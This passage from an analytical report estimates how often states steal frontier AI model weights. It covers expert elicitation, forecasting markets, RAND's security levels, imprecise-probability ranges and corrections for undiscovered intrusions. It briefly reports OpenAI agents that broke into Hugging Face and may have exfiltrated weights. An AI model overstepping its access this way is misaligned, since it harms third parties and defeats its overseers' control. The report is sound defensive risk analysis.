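Their score multiplied calibration by information, and the advantage of performance weighting came from information. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. That trade may suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but it suits an insurer less, because a distribution that is too narrow can leave out the high rates that would bankrupt the insurer.

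In 2008, Robert Clemen reanalysed 14 studies, leaving out one seed question at a time, and found no significant advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the combined answer is scored on that question.

Neither test shows that an expert who does well on seed questions also does well on the question of interest. For theft of model weights, the two kinds of question differ widely, because nobody knows the answer to any question about how often states steal them. An expert who has memorised breach statistics could receive most of the weighting in the combined estimate while knowing nothing about foreign intelligence services.

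### SHELF and IDEA

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which relies on discussion instead of a test. A facilitator gives all the experts the same summary of the evidence. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows the distributions to the group, and the experts explain why they differ. The group then agrees on one distribution, which should describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

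Cooke's formula discards expert C's high estimate because of C's errors on unrelated questions. Under SHELF, the other experts might move towards that estimate if it came from years of investigating state intrusions at chip companies. But a group can also move towards its most senior or most confident member for no good reason.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to keep the discussion while limiting that pressure. The experts first research the question and answer privately, then discuss one another's anonymous answers. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the analyst averages these, so nobody has to agree to a common figure. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop that used the protocol with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. In three hours they produced an average forecast of 34% that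 a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. A panel on weight theft could run the same way.

### What panels have estimated

The closest large surveys concern broader risks. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. If a panel disagreed as much about weight theft, its answers could justify almost any security budget, and reporting only the median would hide that. In the optional cybersecurity section, 57% of the 42 respondents expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers, but this result doesn't provide a rate of compromise.

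Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. One question was about annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. The published highlights contain no forecast of weight theft, but the FBI publishes its totals every year, so forecasts of them could serve as seed questions for a panel on weight theft.

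### Published forecasts of weight theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, includes two workshop polls. Most of the other forecasts come from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, where people bet play money.

Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) concerned a single Meta model. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* covers all frontier developers. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* depends on a disclosure by Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a* also requires someone to identify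 the thief.

| Source | Date of value | Question | Forecasters | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Closed January 2023 | Will the weights "be made publicly available via a leak or hack by 2023"? | 57 | 1%; the answer was no |
| Dean | 16 November 2024 | A state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company before 2030" | 27 | 78% agreed |
| Metaculus | 28 December 2024 | Will weights of any system "developed by a frontier AI lab be stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030"? | 6 | 65% |
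| Dean | 23 January 2025 | If a state steals frontier weights in 2027, the US government "will find out about the theft in under a month" | 10 | 46.9% |
| Manifold | 16 December 2025 | Will a Russian group "be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier AI developer before 2030"? | 3 | 50% |
| Manifold | 9 May 2026 | Will a developer disclose before 2027 that a model's weights "were compromised in a cyberattack"? | 36 | 41% |
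| Metaculus | 9 September 2026 | Will anyone confirm before 2027 that the agents "exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights"? | 14 | 7% |

The 78% is the share of workshop participants who agreed with the statement, not the chance of a theft, which each of them may have put anywhere from just over 50% to nearly 100%. The 65% may not be the crowd's own forecast, because the Metaculus page labels it a forecast of the crowd's median. The 50% price comes from only three traders, so it is very weak evidence about Russia.

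A correct forecast can reveal little, as the one settled question shows. The forecasters correctly predicted that the weights of Meta's model would not leak by 2023, but the weights of LLaMA, another Meta model, leaked about two months after that deadline.

### Turning five years into one

The 65% can illustrate how to convert a multi-year forecast, with the caveat about its label. From the end of December 2024 to the start of 2030 is five years. If Λ is the combined rate for all the developers,

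1 − e^(−5Λ) = 0.65

Λ = −ln(0.35)/5 = 0.21

The annual probability of at least one theft or leak is 1 − e^(−0.21), or 19%. Dividing the rate of 0.21 per year equally among five developers gives 0.042 per firm-year, or an annual probability of 4.1% for each firm.

This conversion assumes a Poisson process with a constant rate, five equally exposed developers, and forecasters who answered the question as written. Metaculus' question covers any frontier developer, so if the forecasters had ten firms in mind, the rate per firm halves to 0.021. The question also covers leaks and thefts by anyone. If there were ten firms and only a quarter of these events were thefts by a state, the rate in the running example's terms would be about 0.005. No published forecast gives the share of events that are thefts by a state.

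Disagreement among the forecasters also changes the result. Suppose half of them believed 95% and the other half 35%, which averages 65%. Converting each belief separately gives annual probabilities of 45% and 8%. These average 27% for the first year, compared with 19% from converting the 65% average. The first-year figure is higher because the forecasters who expect a theft mostly expect it soon. An analyst who has the individual forecasts should therefore convert each one before averaging.

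### Stolen, leaked and announced

A question about weights being "stolen or leaked" can resolve as yes even if no spy was involved. Weights are stolen when somebody copies them without permission, and a theft can stay secret indefinitely. They have leaked when they become available to people who were not supposed to have them. Someone with legitimate access can leak them without breaking in, as happened with LLaMA and Mistral's model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

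An announcement requires more than a theft:

P(announced) = P(stolen) × P(discovered, if stolen) × P(announced, if discovered)

Suppose the chance of a theft in some year is 20%, the victim discovers half of such thefts before the deadline, and it announces half of those. The chance of an announcement is then 5%. A developer may also have no legal duty to announce a theft. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether rules on reporting safety incidents covered the Hugging Face break-in. It thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A theft of weights might meet that condition more easily, but a developer's lawyers could still dispute it.

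Not every theft or leak is announced, so an announcement must be less likely than a theft or leak over the same period and for the same firms. The published figures are hard to reconcile with this. On 9 May 2026, with 0.65 years left in the year, Manifold's traders gave a 41% chance of an announcement before 2027. If all of that came from new thefts, the combined rate for four developers would be −ln(0.59)/0.65, or 0.81 a year, nearly four times the rate implied by the 65% forecast for thefts and leaks anywhere at the frontier. Some of the 41% may instead reflect old thefts still to be disclosed, because the market also counts earlier attacks that happened after it opened. The forecasts also come from different people at different times. Even so, at least one of the figures is probably a poor guide to the rate.

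The 7% for the question about OpenAI's agents is likewise the chance that the agents took weights and that someone confirms it before 2027. If a theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed by then, the implied chance of a theft would be 14%. Such a theft would not count in the running example, because the agents were not working for a state.

### Whether experts can know

Averaging reduces the errors that differ from expert to expert, but not the ones they share. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n experts is

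σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts never raises that number above two. The correlation could well be high here, because most outsiders read the same incident reports, which leave out undetected intrusions. People who attend an AI security workshop are also more likely than most to think that AI developers are in danger.

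The main remedy is a more varied panel. An insurer, a former intelligence officer and a professional forecaster rely on different information, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The information experts share can also be correct. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. That supports experts' judgment of what attackers can do, but not of how often they succeed against a particular firm.

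Experts may also anchor on figures they have already seen. In one survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5% or one in 15 million, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Published forecasts of weight theft also influence one another. An automated trader on Manifold bet against an announcement, partly on the basis of AI 2027's security forecast, which had drawn on the workshop polls. Treating the polls, the forecast and the market as independent sources would count some opinions more than once.

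SHELF and IDEA reduce anchoring by having experts answer privately before they see anyone else's answers. Asking for the extremes before the median also helps, because experts who start with a best guess tend to set their ranges too close to it. An analyst can test for anchoring by asking half the panel for a percentage and the other half for thefts per 1,000 firm-years. If the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of ten, much of the difference probably comes from the wording.

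The hardest objection to answer is that experts on weight theft almost never learn whether they were right, so experience makes them more confident but not necessarily more accurate. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who puts the annual probability of a state stealing a developer's weights at 1% may never see a result that distinguishes 1% from 3%.

Some evidence suggests that expertise can still improve forecasts under such conditions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear result is encouraging because nuclear programmes, like weight theft, are secret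 state projects. But a nuclear test eventually reveals a successful programme, while a state can run a stolen model for years without revealing it.

A panel can get faster feedback by also forecasting events that will become public within a year, such as how many developers confirm a hostile intrusion. Experts who forecast these events badly should have less influence on the estimate for weight theft. Those who forecast them well have shown that they understand visible intrusions, but the analyst still has to decide how far that knowledge extends to intrusions that states manage to hide.

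## Fifth view: decline to give one number

Priors, comparable firms and expert estimates all depend on judgments that the developers' own record can't confirm. Analysts who take the fifth view think 20 firm-years without a confirmed theft can't support a single probability, and that publishing one would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some describe what different attackers could do, without estimating how often they try. Others report a range of probabilities.

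### Capability instead of frequency

RAND (2024) took the first approach in its report on securing model weights. It sorted cyber operations into five levels of capacity and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The table summarises the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up.

| Level | Type of operation | People and time | Budget for the operation | Protection at the matching security level |
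|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stops them |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stops most |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Likely stops them |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Likely stops most |
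| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they already have access. The budgets exclude the tools and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades, so an operation may cost the state much less than an outside observer would expect.

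RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI developers. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights, ranging from password guessing and bribery to a military takeover. They found evidence of real attacks for most of these. They included a few others because several experts reported unpublished cases, or because most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely.

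The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each level of attacker. The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to discuss the results. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough averages.

Each score describes the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic security. The attack counts as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. An analyst therefore can't infer the chance of a complete theft from the scores, especially for a developer with much better defences.

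The scores helped determine the security level at which each protection is introduced. As a rule, this is the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack the protection is meant to stop. Eight attack vectors score 1 for the three weaker types of attacker and higher for at least one of the other two. A developer could leave those eight aside if it were worried only about criminals, but not if it were worried about states.

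### Planning without a base rate

A planner can use these levels without knowing how often such operations occur (the base rate). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the question as conditional, asking what protection an organisation would probably need if it wants to withstand an attacker of a given capability. A developer that wants to withstand criminal syndicates can compare its defences with the SL3 list to see what is missing. It also learns that spending more on software security won't make up for weak staff vetting, because an intruder needs only one open route.

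*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. If that is right, strong defences probably don't explain why no thefts by states have been confirmed. States may rarely have tried, or may have succeeded without anyone confirming it.

The security levels can't show which of these happened. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but that capacity doesn't determine how many they aim at AI developers. If a developer's security level stops 80% of such operations, one attempt a year would produce 0.2 thefts per firm-year, while one attempt every 20 years would produce 0.01.

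The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers, who are the ones that matter for the running example. They largely agreed on what amateurs and criminals can do. But some thought SL3 protections would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A planner who prepared for the worst attacker would choose SL5, which RAND considered unattainable in 2024.

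RAND's later work keeps the conditional approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied it to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. They did not try to quantify the harm from a theft. They suggested that a developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The developer has to make that judgment about frequency itself.

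*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to postpone part of that judgment. The draft covers the preparations that take years, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. A developer that follows this plan can wait for better evidence before accepting the full restrictions of SL5, but has to start paying for the preparations now.

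Better evidence may depend on developers sharing what they know. *AI Security Priorities*, by RAND researchers, the security company Irregular and others, reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance and security audits seventh. Shared incident reports would give analysts more cases to count, and audits would show which level a developer has reached. The paper discloses that Irregular sells such audits.

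### A range from a set of priors

Analysts who want to keep probabilities can use imprecise probability, which replaces the single prior with a set of priors. They update every prior in the set on the same record and report the lowest and highest results, called the lower and upper probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference also considers a set of priors but reports only the worst result.

The set can't include every possible prior, because the range would then stay at 0 to 100% forever. One prior would put all its probability on a 99% annual chance of theft and another would put it all on 0%, and no number of quiet years could change either. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) recounts a proof by the statistician Peter Walley that, under certain principles, including every prior is the only coherent way to express complete ignorance. Walley's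 practical solution was a smaller set whose range starts at 0 to 100% but can narrow with evidence.

He set out the best-known version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). When each firm-year has only two possible outcomes, theft or no theft, the priors are

Beta(st, s(1 − t))

where t is the prior mean and s is the weight of the prior, measured in firm-years. The analyst fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. After x thefts in n firm-years, each prior gives the next firm-year a probability of theft of

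(x + st)/(n + s)

With no thefts in 20 firm-years, this is st/(20 + s), which approaches 0 as t approaches 0 and s/(20 + s) as t approaches 1.

The range narrows more slowly when s is larger. Its width is s/(n + s), so it halves after the first s firm-years. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With two outcomes, s = 1 gives the priors the same weight as Jeffreys' prior, and s = 2 gives them the same weight as a uniform prior. The table also includes a larger value for comparison and assumes that all five developers have the same chance of theft.

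| s | One firm, next year | At least one of five firms, next year | One firm, next year, if one theft came to light in the 20 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4.8% | 0 to 20% | 4.8% to 9.5% |
| 2 | 0 to 9.1% | 0 to 35% | 4.5% to 14% |
| 10 | 0 to 33% | 0 to 85% | 3.3% to 37% |

The lower end stays at zero because the set includes priors with means arbitrarily close to zero, and those priors predict a clean record. Another thousand firm-years without a discovered theft would lower the upper end but leave the lower end at zero. A single discovered theft would raise the lower end above zero. An analyst could also raise it by excluding very low prior means. With s = 2 and a prior mean of at least 1%, the lower end is 0.09%, but the analyst would have to justify the 1% with something outside the record.

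One advantage of Walley's model is that its range doesn't depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. With a uniform prior and a single category of theft, the chance of a theft in the next firm-year is 1/22, or 4.5%. If the analyst instead splits theft into RAND's nine categories of attack and gives all ten outcomes, including no theft, a uniform prior, the chance of a theft rises to 9/30, or 30%, even though nothing about the developers has changed. With s = 2, Walley's range is 0 to 9.1% in both cases.

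The model's weak point is that an analyst who adopts it to avoid choosing a prior still has to choose s, and after a clean record that choice largely determines the upper end. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) applied the model to failures that disable several components at once. It concluded that s = 2 is a very poor choice when the count is zero, because it pulls the estimates much too close to zero, and that a larger s is needed. At s = 10, the upper end for one developer is 33%.

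The range also assumes that somebody discovers every theft. If any theft can go unnoticed, the upper end returns to 100%, because someone whose prior makes a theft nearly certain every year can explain the clean record as a run of missed thefts. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) examines this kind of problem.

### Choosing between two budgets

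A range is useful to a security team only if the team can make decisions with it. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on protecting its weights and is considering $30 million, which would cut the chance of theft by 80%. A theft would cost it $1 billion. If p is the annual chance of theft under the current budget, the expected annual costs in millions of dollars are

current budget: 10 + 1,000p

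larger budget: 30 + 200p

The current budget is cheaper if p is below 2.5%, and the larger one is cheaper if p is above it. Both of Walley's suggested ranges contain 2.5%, so the developer needs a rule for choosing between the budgets.

| | Expected cost if p = 0 | Expected cost if p = 4.8% | Expected cost if p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current budget | $10 million | $58 million | $101 million |
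| Larger budget | $30 million | $40 million | $48 million |

Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. The worst case for both budgets is the upper end of the range, where the larger budget costs less overall whether s is 1 or 2. Maximin therefore selects the larger budget, but the rest of the range has no effect on that choice. If the upper end is high enough, maximin can justify almost any expense that reduces the risk.

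Minimax regret also accounts for the cost of unnecessary caution. Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the best option for the same value of p, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The larger budget's regret is greatest at p = 0, where the developer has wasted $20 million. The current budget's regret is greatest at the upper end of the range for p. With s = 2 this is $53 million, so the rule selects the larger budget. With s = 1 it is $18 million, so the rule selects the current budget by a narrow margin.

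A robustness check is a search for an option that is acceptable at every probability in the range, even if it isn't always the best. Suppose the developer's board will accept an expected cost of up to $50 million a year. With the larger budget, the expected cost stays within that limit throughout the range for s = 2, but with the current budget it exceeds the limit once p is above 4%. The board can therefore approve the larger budget without deciding which probability in the range is correct.

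### Whether every budget implies a probability

Critics of the fifth view say that the developer's choice of budget implies a probability anyway. If it chooses the larger budget, it acts as though p were above 2.5%, and if it keeps the current one, it acts as though p were below that. Having more budgets to choose from makes the implied figure more exact. If every extra $10 million halved the chance of theft, a developer that spent exactly $20 million extra would be acting as though it wanted to minimise expected cost and believed that p was 5.8%. The critics conclude that the developer should state the figure openly so that others can challenge it.

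The calculation is worth doing, because an implied probability of 40% or 0.001% would suggest that something had gone wrong. But it doesn't show what the developer believes. Two developers could both accept Walley's range for s = 1, from 0 to 4.8%, and still choose different budgets. One might use maximin and choose the larger budget, while the other uses minimax regret and keeps the current one. A critic would wrongly infer that they disagree about the danger, when they differ only in which mistake they would rather avoid.

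Defenders of the range add that a budget only has to perform well enough across the whole range, as the larger budget does by meeting the board's limit throughout. This is a good reply when such a budget exists. But with s = 10, the expected cost of the larger budget could reach $97 million, and neither budget would meet the limit. The board would then have to raise its limit, find a better option or argue that the highest probabilities are implausible, which would reopen the dispute about priors.

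The reply is less helpful to an insurer, which has to quote one price. If a policy pays $100 million for a theft, a range of 0 to 9.1% puts the expected payout between zero and $9.1 million a year. To break even at every probability in the range, the insurer would have to charge at least $9.1 million, but a competitor willing to commit to an estimate of 2% could offer the same cover for little more than $2 million.

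## How much of the recent past is still undiscovered?

The zero-event bound, the posteriors and the ranges in the fifth view all treat the 20 firm-years without a known theft as if no theft occurred in them. That may be nearly right for 2023, but the record for 2026 is much weaker evidence, because a developer whose weights were stolen in November has had only weeks to notice. This problem is called right truncation, and an analyst who knows how long discovery usually takes can correct for it.

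### Shrinking the exposure

Let F(t) be the chance that an intrusion reaches the analyst's data within t years of the intruder's entry. An intrusion that began at time s is in the data by now with probability F(now − s). If the data include four intrusions from a period for which F is 0.4, the best estimate of the true number is 4/0.4, or ten.

Dividing doesn't help when the count is zero, because zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. The analyst can shrink the exposure instead. In a thin slice of time, the chance of a theft that somebody has since discovered is λF(now − s) times the length of the slice, where the original formula had just λ times the length. Multiplying the slices together as before gives

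P(no known theft) = e^(−λE)

where E is the effective exposure, the sum of F(now − s) over all the time observed. For one firm observed for T years, E works out as T minus the average delay, with any delay longer than T counted as T. So each firm loses its average discovery delay from the record.

The simplest curve for F is the exponential, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the mean delay. It assumes that a hidden intrusion is as likely to come to light in one month as in any other. For k firms it gives

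E = k × [T − m(1 − e^(−T/m))]

With a mean delay of one year, the running example's exposure falls from 20 firm-years to 5 × (4 − 0.98), or 15.1, and the bound rises from 0.15 to 2.996/15.1, or 0.20. With a mean delay of two years, the exposure falls to 11.4 and the bound rises to 0.26. One firm's annual probability of being compromised is then at most 18% with the one-year delay and 23% with the two-year delay, compared with 14% before the correction. The upper bound on the annual probability that at least one of the five firms is compromised rises from 53% to 63% and 73%, respectively.

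Most of the lost exposure comes from the latest year:

| Year | Firm-years observed | Effective firm-years, mean delay of one year | Effective firm-years, mean delay of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 4.84 | 4.12 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4.57 | 3.55 |
| 2025 | 5 | 3.84 | 2.61 |
| 2026 | 5 | 1.84 | 1.07 |
| Total | 20 | 15.09 | 11.35 |

An insurer pricing a policy for 2027 probably cares most about 2026, but with a two-year discovery delay, the five firm-years of 2026 provide little more evidence than one fully observed firm-year.

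The record becomes more informative as it ages. If another year passes and nobody discovers a theft that occurred between 2023 and 2026, the effective exposure for those four years rises from 11.4 to 14.8 firm-years, and the bound falls from 0.26 back to 0.20.

The correction matters less to an analyst with a strong prior. The constrained prior with a mean of 0.02 counts as much as 25 firm-years of data. The correction reduces the observed firm-years but not those 25, so the posterior mean rises only from 0.011 to 0.012 or 0.014. But that analyst should still allow for hidden thefts. At a rate of 0.05 and a mean delay of two years, the chance that the 20 firm-years contain at least one undiscovered theft is 35%. In a Poisson process, hidden thefts are independent of discovered ones, so for any given rate, finding no thefts doesn't lower that chance.

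### Estimating the delays

The obvious way to estimate F is to look at the delays of known cases, but as with the early COVID-19 deaths, those delays are too short on average. Suppose that investigators covering a large group of firms know of these intrusions at the end of 2026 (the numbers are invented):

| Year of entry | Found in the same year | Found one year later | Found two years later | Known so far |
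|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 66 |
| 2025 | 50 | 25 | Still to come | 75 |
| 2026 | 60 | Still to come | Still to come | 60 |

Of the 201 known intrusions, 150 (75%) were discovered in the same year the intruder got in. That share overestimates how often intrusions are discovered that quickly, because the table can include an intrusion from 2026 only if it was discovered that same year.

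The method statisticians developed for AIDS data avoids this by working backwards from the longest delay. Of the 66 known intrusions from 2024, victims had found 60, or 91%, by the end of 2025. Of the 135 intrusions from 2024 and 2025 that victims found by the end of the year after entry, they found 90, or 67%, in the year of entry. Multiplying the two shares gives 61% found in the year of entry. Each share includes only intrusions from years old enough to cover the whole period it measures, so recent intrusions can't distort it. Dividing the 60 known intrusions from 2026 by 61% gives an estimate of 99.

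Insurers have the same problem with claims that customers have not reported yet, which they call "incurred but not reported". Their standard tool, the chain ladder, works forwards, multiplying recent counts by the growth seen in earlier years. The combined count for 2024 and 2025 grew from 90 to 135 in the year after entry, a factor of 1.5, and the count for 2024 then grew from 60 to 66, a factor of 1.1. The corrected figure for 2025 is therefore 75 × 1.1, or 82.5. For 2026 it is 60 × 1.5 × 1.1, or 99, the same as in the AIDS method, because each factor is one divided by the matching share in that method. Intrusions therefore probably rose by a fifth in 2026, although the raw total fell from 75 to 60.

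The basic chain ladder gives a single figure and assumes that delays follow the same pattern every year. In Bayesian nowcasting, which is common in disease surveillance, the analyst fits a probability model to the filled cells and simulates the empty ones. The model can allow for delays that change over time, and the simulations give a range as well as a best estimate.

None of these methods would work on the five developers alone, since every cell in their table is zero. The data on delays has to come from other victims.

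### A test on data breaches

Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, tried nowcasting on American data breaches. They took publicly reported incidents from 2018 to 2023 from the Identity Theft Resource Center and dropped those with no figure for the number of people affected. They also dropped incidents that took more than twelve months to be reported. For breaches that happened in month t and became public in the d-th month afterwards, their model is

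n(t, d) ~ Negative binomial(p, r)

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α₀ + α₁t + α₂d/12

ln r = β₀ + β₁t + β₂d/12

The negative binomial distribution allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. The t terms let the number of breaches change over the years, and the d terms let it change with the length of the delay. The researchers fitted the model to what was public by the end of 2022 and checked its forecasts against the reports that came out in 2023.

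For each combination of month and delay, the model missed the true count by 2.3 incidents on average. The basic chain ladder missed by 14.4, and three more elaborate variants missed by between 5.4 and 8.4. The variant by the actuary Thomas Mack normally gives the same forecasts as the basic version, but here it missed by only 5.8, so the ranking may depend partly on how the researchers set up each method.

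The paper reports its 2022 results in dollars, at $4.35 million per breach. Converted back into incidents, they show that 1,309 of that year's breaches were public at the end of December. The model predicted that another 413 would become public, and 372 did. Its forecast for the whole year was only 2.4% too high, but most of those breaches were already public. Its forecast for the hidden breaches alone was 11% too high, which is still close enough to be useful to an insurer.

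This is only one test, on one year of breaches, and the reported data are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues report a sample of 859 incidents over six years, but the dollar figures imply 1,681 in 2022 alone. The twelve-month limit is a larger problem for estimating theft by states, because spies often stay hidden for longer than that.

### How long spies stay hidden

The best-known figures on dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to the victim's discovery of it, come from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days across all incidents, up from 11 in 2024, and 122 days for espionage. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese state hackers used to keep access to victims' networks, the average was 393 days.

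*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM intruders placing the malware in the memory of network devices that can't run ordinary security software and have little storage for investigators to examine. This is partly why the intruders lasted so long. The malware often survived reboots and repairs. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the attacks affected dozens of organisations and dated back at least three years.

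The table converts each figure into a bound for the running example, assuming an exponential curve and no further delay before the case becomes public.

| Delay assumed | Mean delay | Effective firm-years | Upper bound per firm-year | One firm, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0.15 | 14% |
| All incidents (median 14 days) | 20 days | 19.7 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Espionage (median 122 days) | 176 days | 17.6 | 0.17 | 16% |
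| BRICKSTORM (mean 393 days) | 393 days | 14.8 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Two years | 730 days | 11.4 | 0.26 | 23% |

The median for all incidents is misleading because it makes truncation seem hardly to matter, and it has two problems. First, it mostly describes other kinds of intruder, since espionage groups made up only 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025. Second, ransomware gangs, unlike spies, have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers.

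The other reason is that the correction depends on the mean, and a median doesn't reflect how long the slow cases take. If five victims find their intruders after two weeks and four need three years, the median is two weeks but the mean is 16 months. IBM's annual study of breached organisations, which Xu and colleagues cite, gives a mean of 204 days to identify a breach in 2023. The study covers different victims from Mandiant's investigations, but some of the gap between IBM's 204 days and Mandiant's 14 probably comes from comparing a mean with a median.

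Even the espionage figures are probably too low, because they cover only the intrusions that victims have found. If a campaign began three years ago, has entered new firms at a steady pace since, and stays hidden for two years on average, the victims that discover it today would report an average dwell time of only about 416 days, because no intrusion is yet more than three years old. That is close to the BRICKSTORM average. If BRICKSTORM is about three years old and spread steadily, its true mean dwell time could be nearly two years, so the bottom row of the table is plausible.

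Missing logs can shorten the figures further. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so after a year-long intrusion they often can't work out how the intruder got in. If investigators then date the entry by the oldest trace they can find, the recorded dwell time will be too short.

In September 2025, Google warned that companies might find traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least another two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. On that timetable, a count made at the end of 2026 would still miss some victims.

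### NXP's two years and six years

Discovery delay also includes disclosure, which can take longer than the discovery itself, as an intrusion at the Dutch chipmaker NXP shows.

Computable, summarising an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, reports that Chinese hackers broke into NXP employees' accounts in late 2017 and searched protected servers for chip designs and company secrets. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that the group got around NXP's two-step logins by changing the phone numbers on the accounts. The hackers, who worked during Chinese office hours, compressed and encrypted mailboxes and network drives, then copied them to cloud services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.

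NXP did not notice the intrusion for more than two years, and it came to light through an investigation at another company. In autumn 2019 the airline Transavia found intruders in its reservation systems. The security firm Fox-IT traced some of the connections to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters, and NXP brought in Fox-IT in early 2020.

NXP told investors in its annual report for 2020 that in January of that year it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems", and that this had caused no material damage. That passage did not mention China or stolen chip designs. According to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, Fox-IT described the attacks on its blog but called the victim only a European semiconductor company. The full story became public in November 2023, the date given in the Council on Foreign Relations'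 *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in a database of state cyber operations.

The dwell time was about two years, but the discovery delay was about six. An analyst counting thefts of chip designs by states at the end of 2019 would have recorded nothing for NXP. At the end of 2022, the analyst could have read the annual report and still lacked the information to count the case. After November 2023, the analyst would have had to add the theft to the count for a year long treated as quiet.

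Suppose a state entered one of the five developers in late 2023 and the case followed the same timetable. The developer would discover the intrusion in early 2026, and the public would learn what had happened in late 2029. If six years were the mean delay, the 20 firm-years would shrink to 5.4 and the bound would rise to 0.55. One case can't establish a mean, and this one attracted attention partly because it was so extreme. But investigators had seen the same group stay longer elsewhere, undetected for up to three years in some networks, according to Security Magazine. Cases at AI developers can also be slow to surface. Linwei Ding was indicted 22 months after his first alleged upload.

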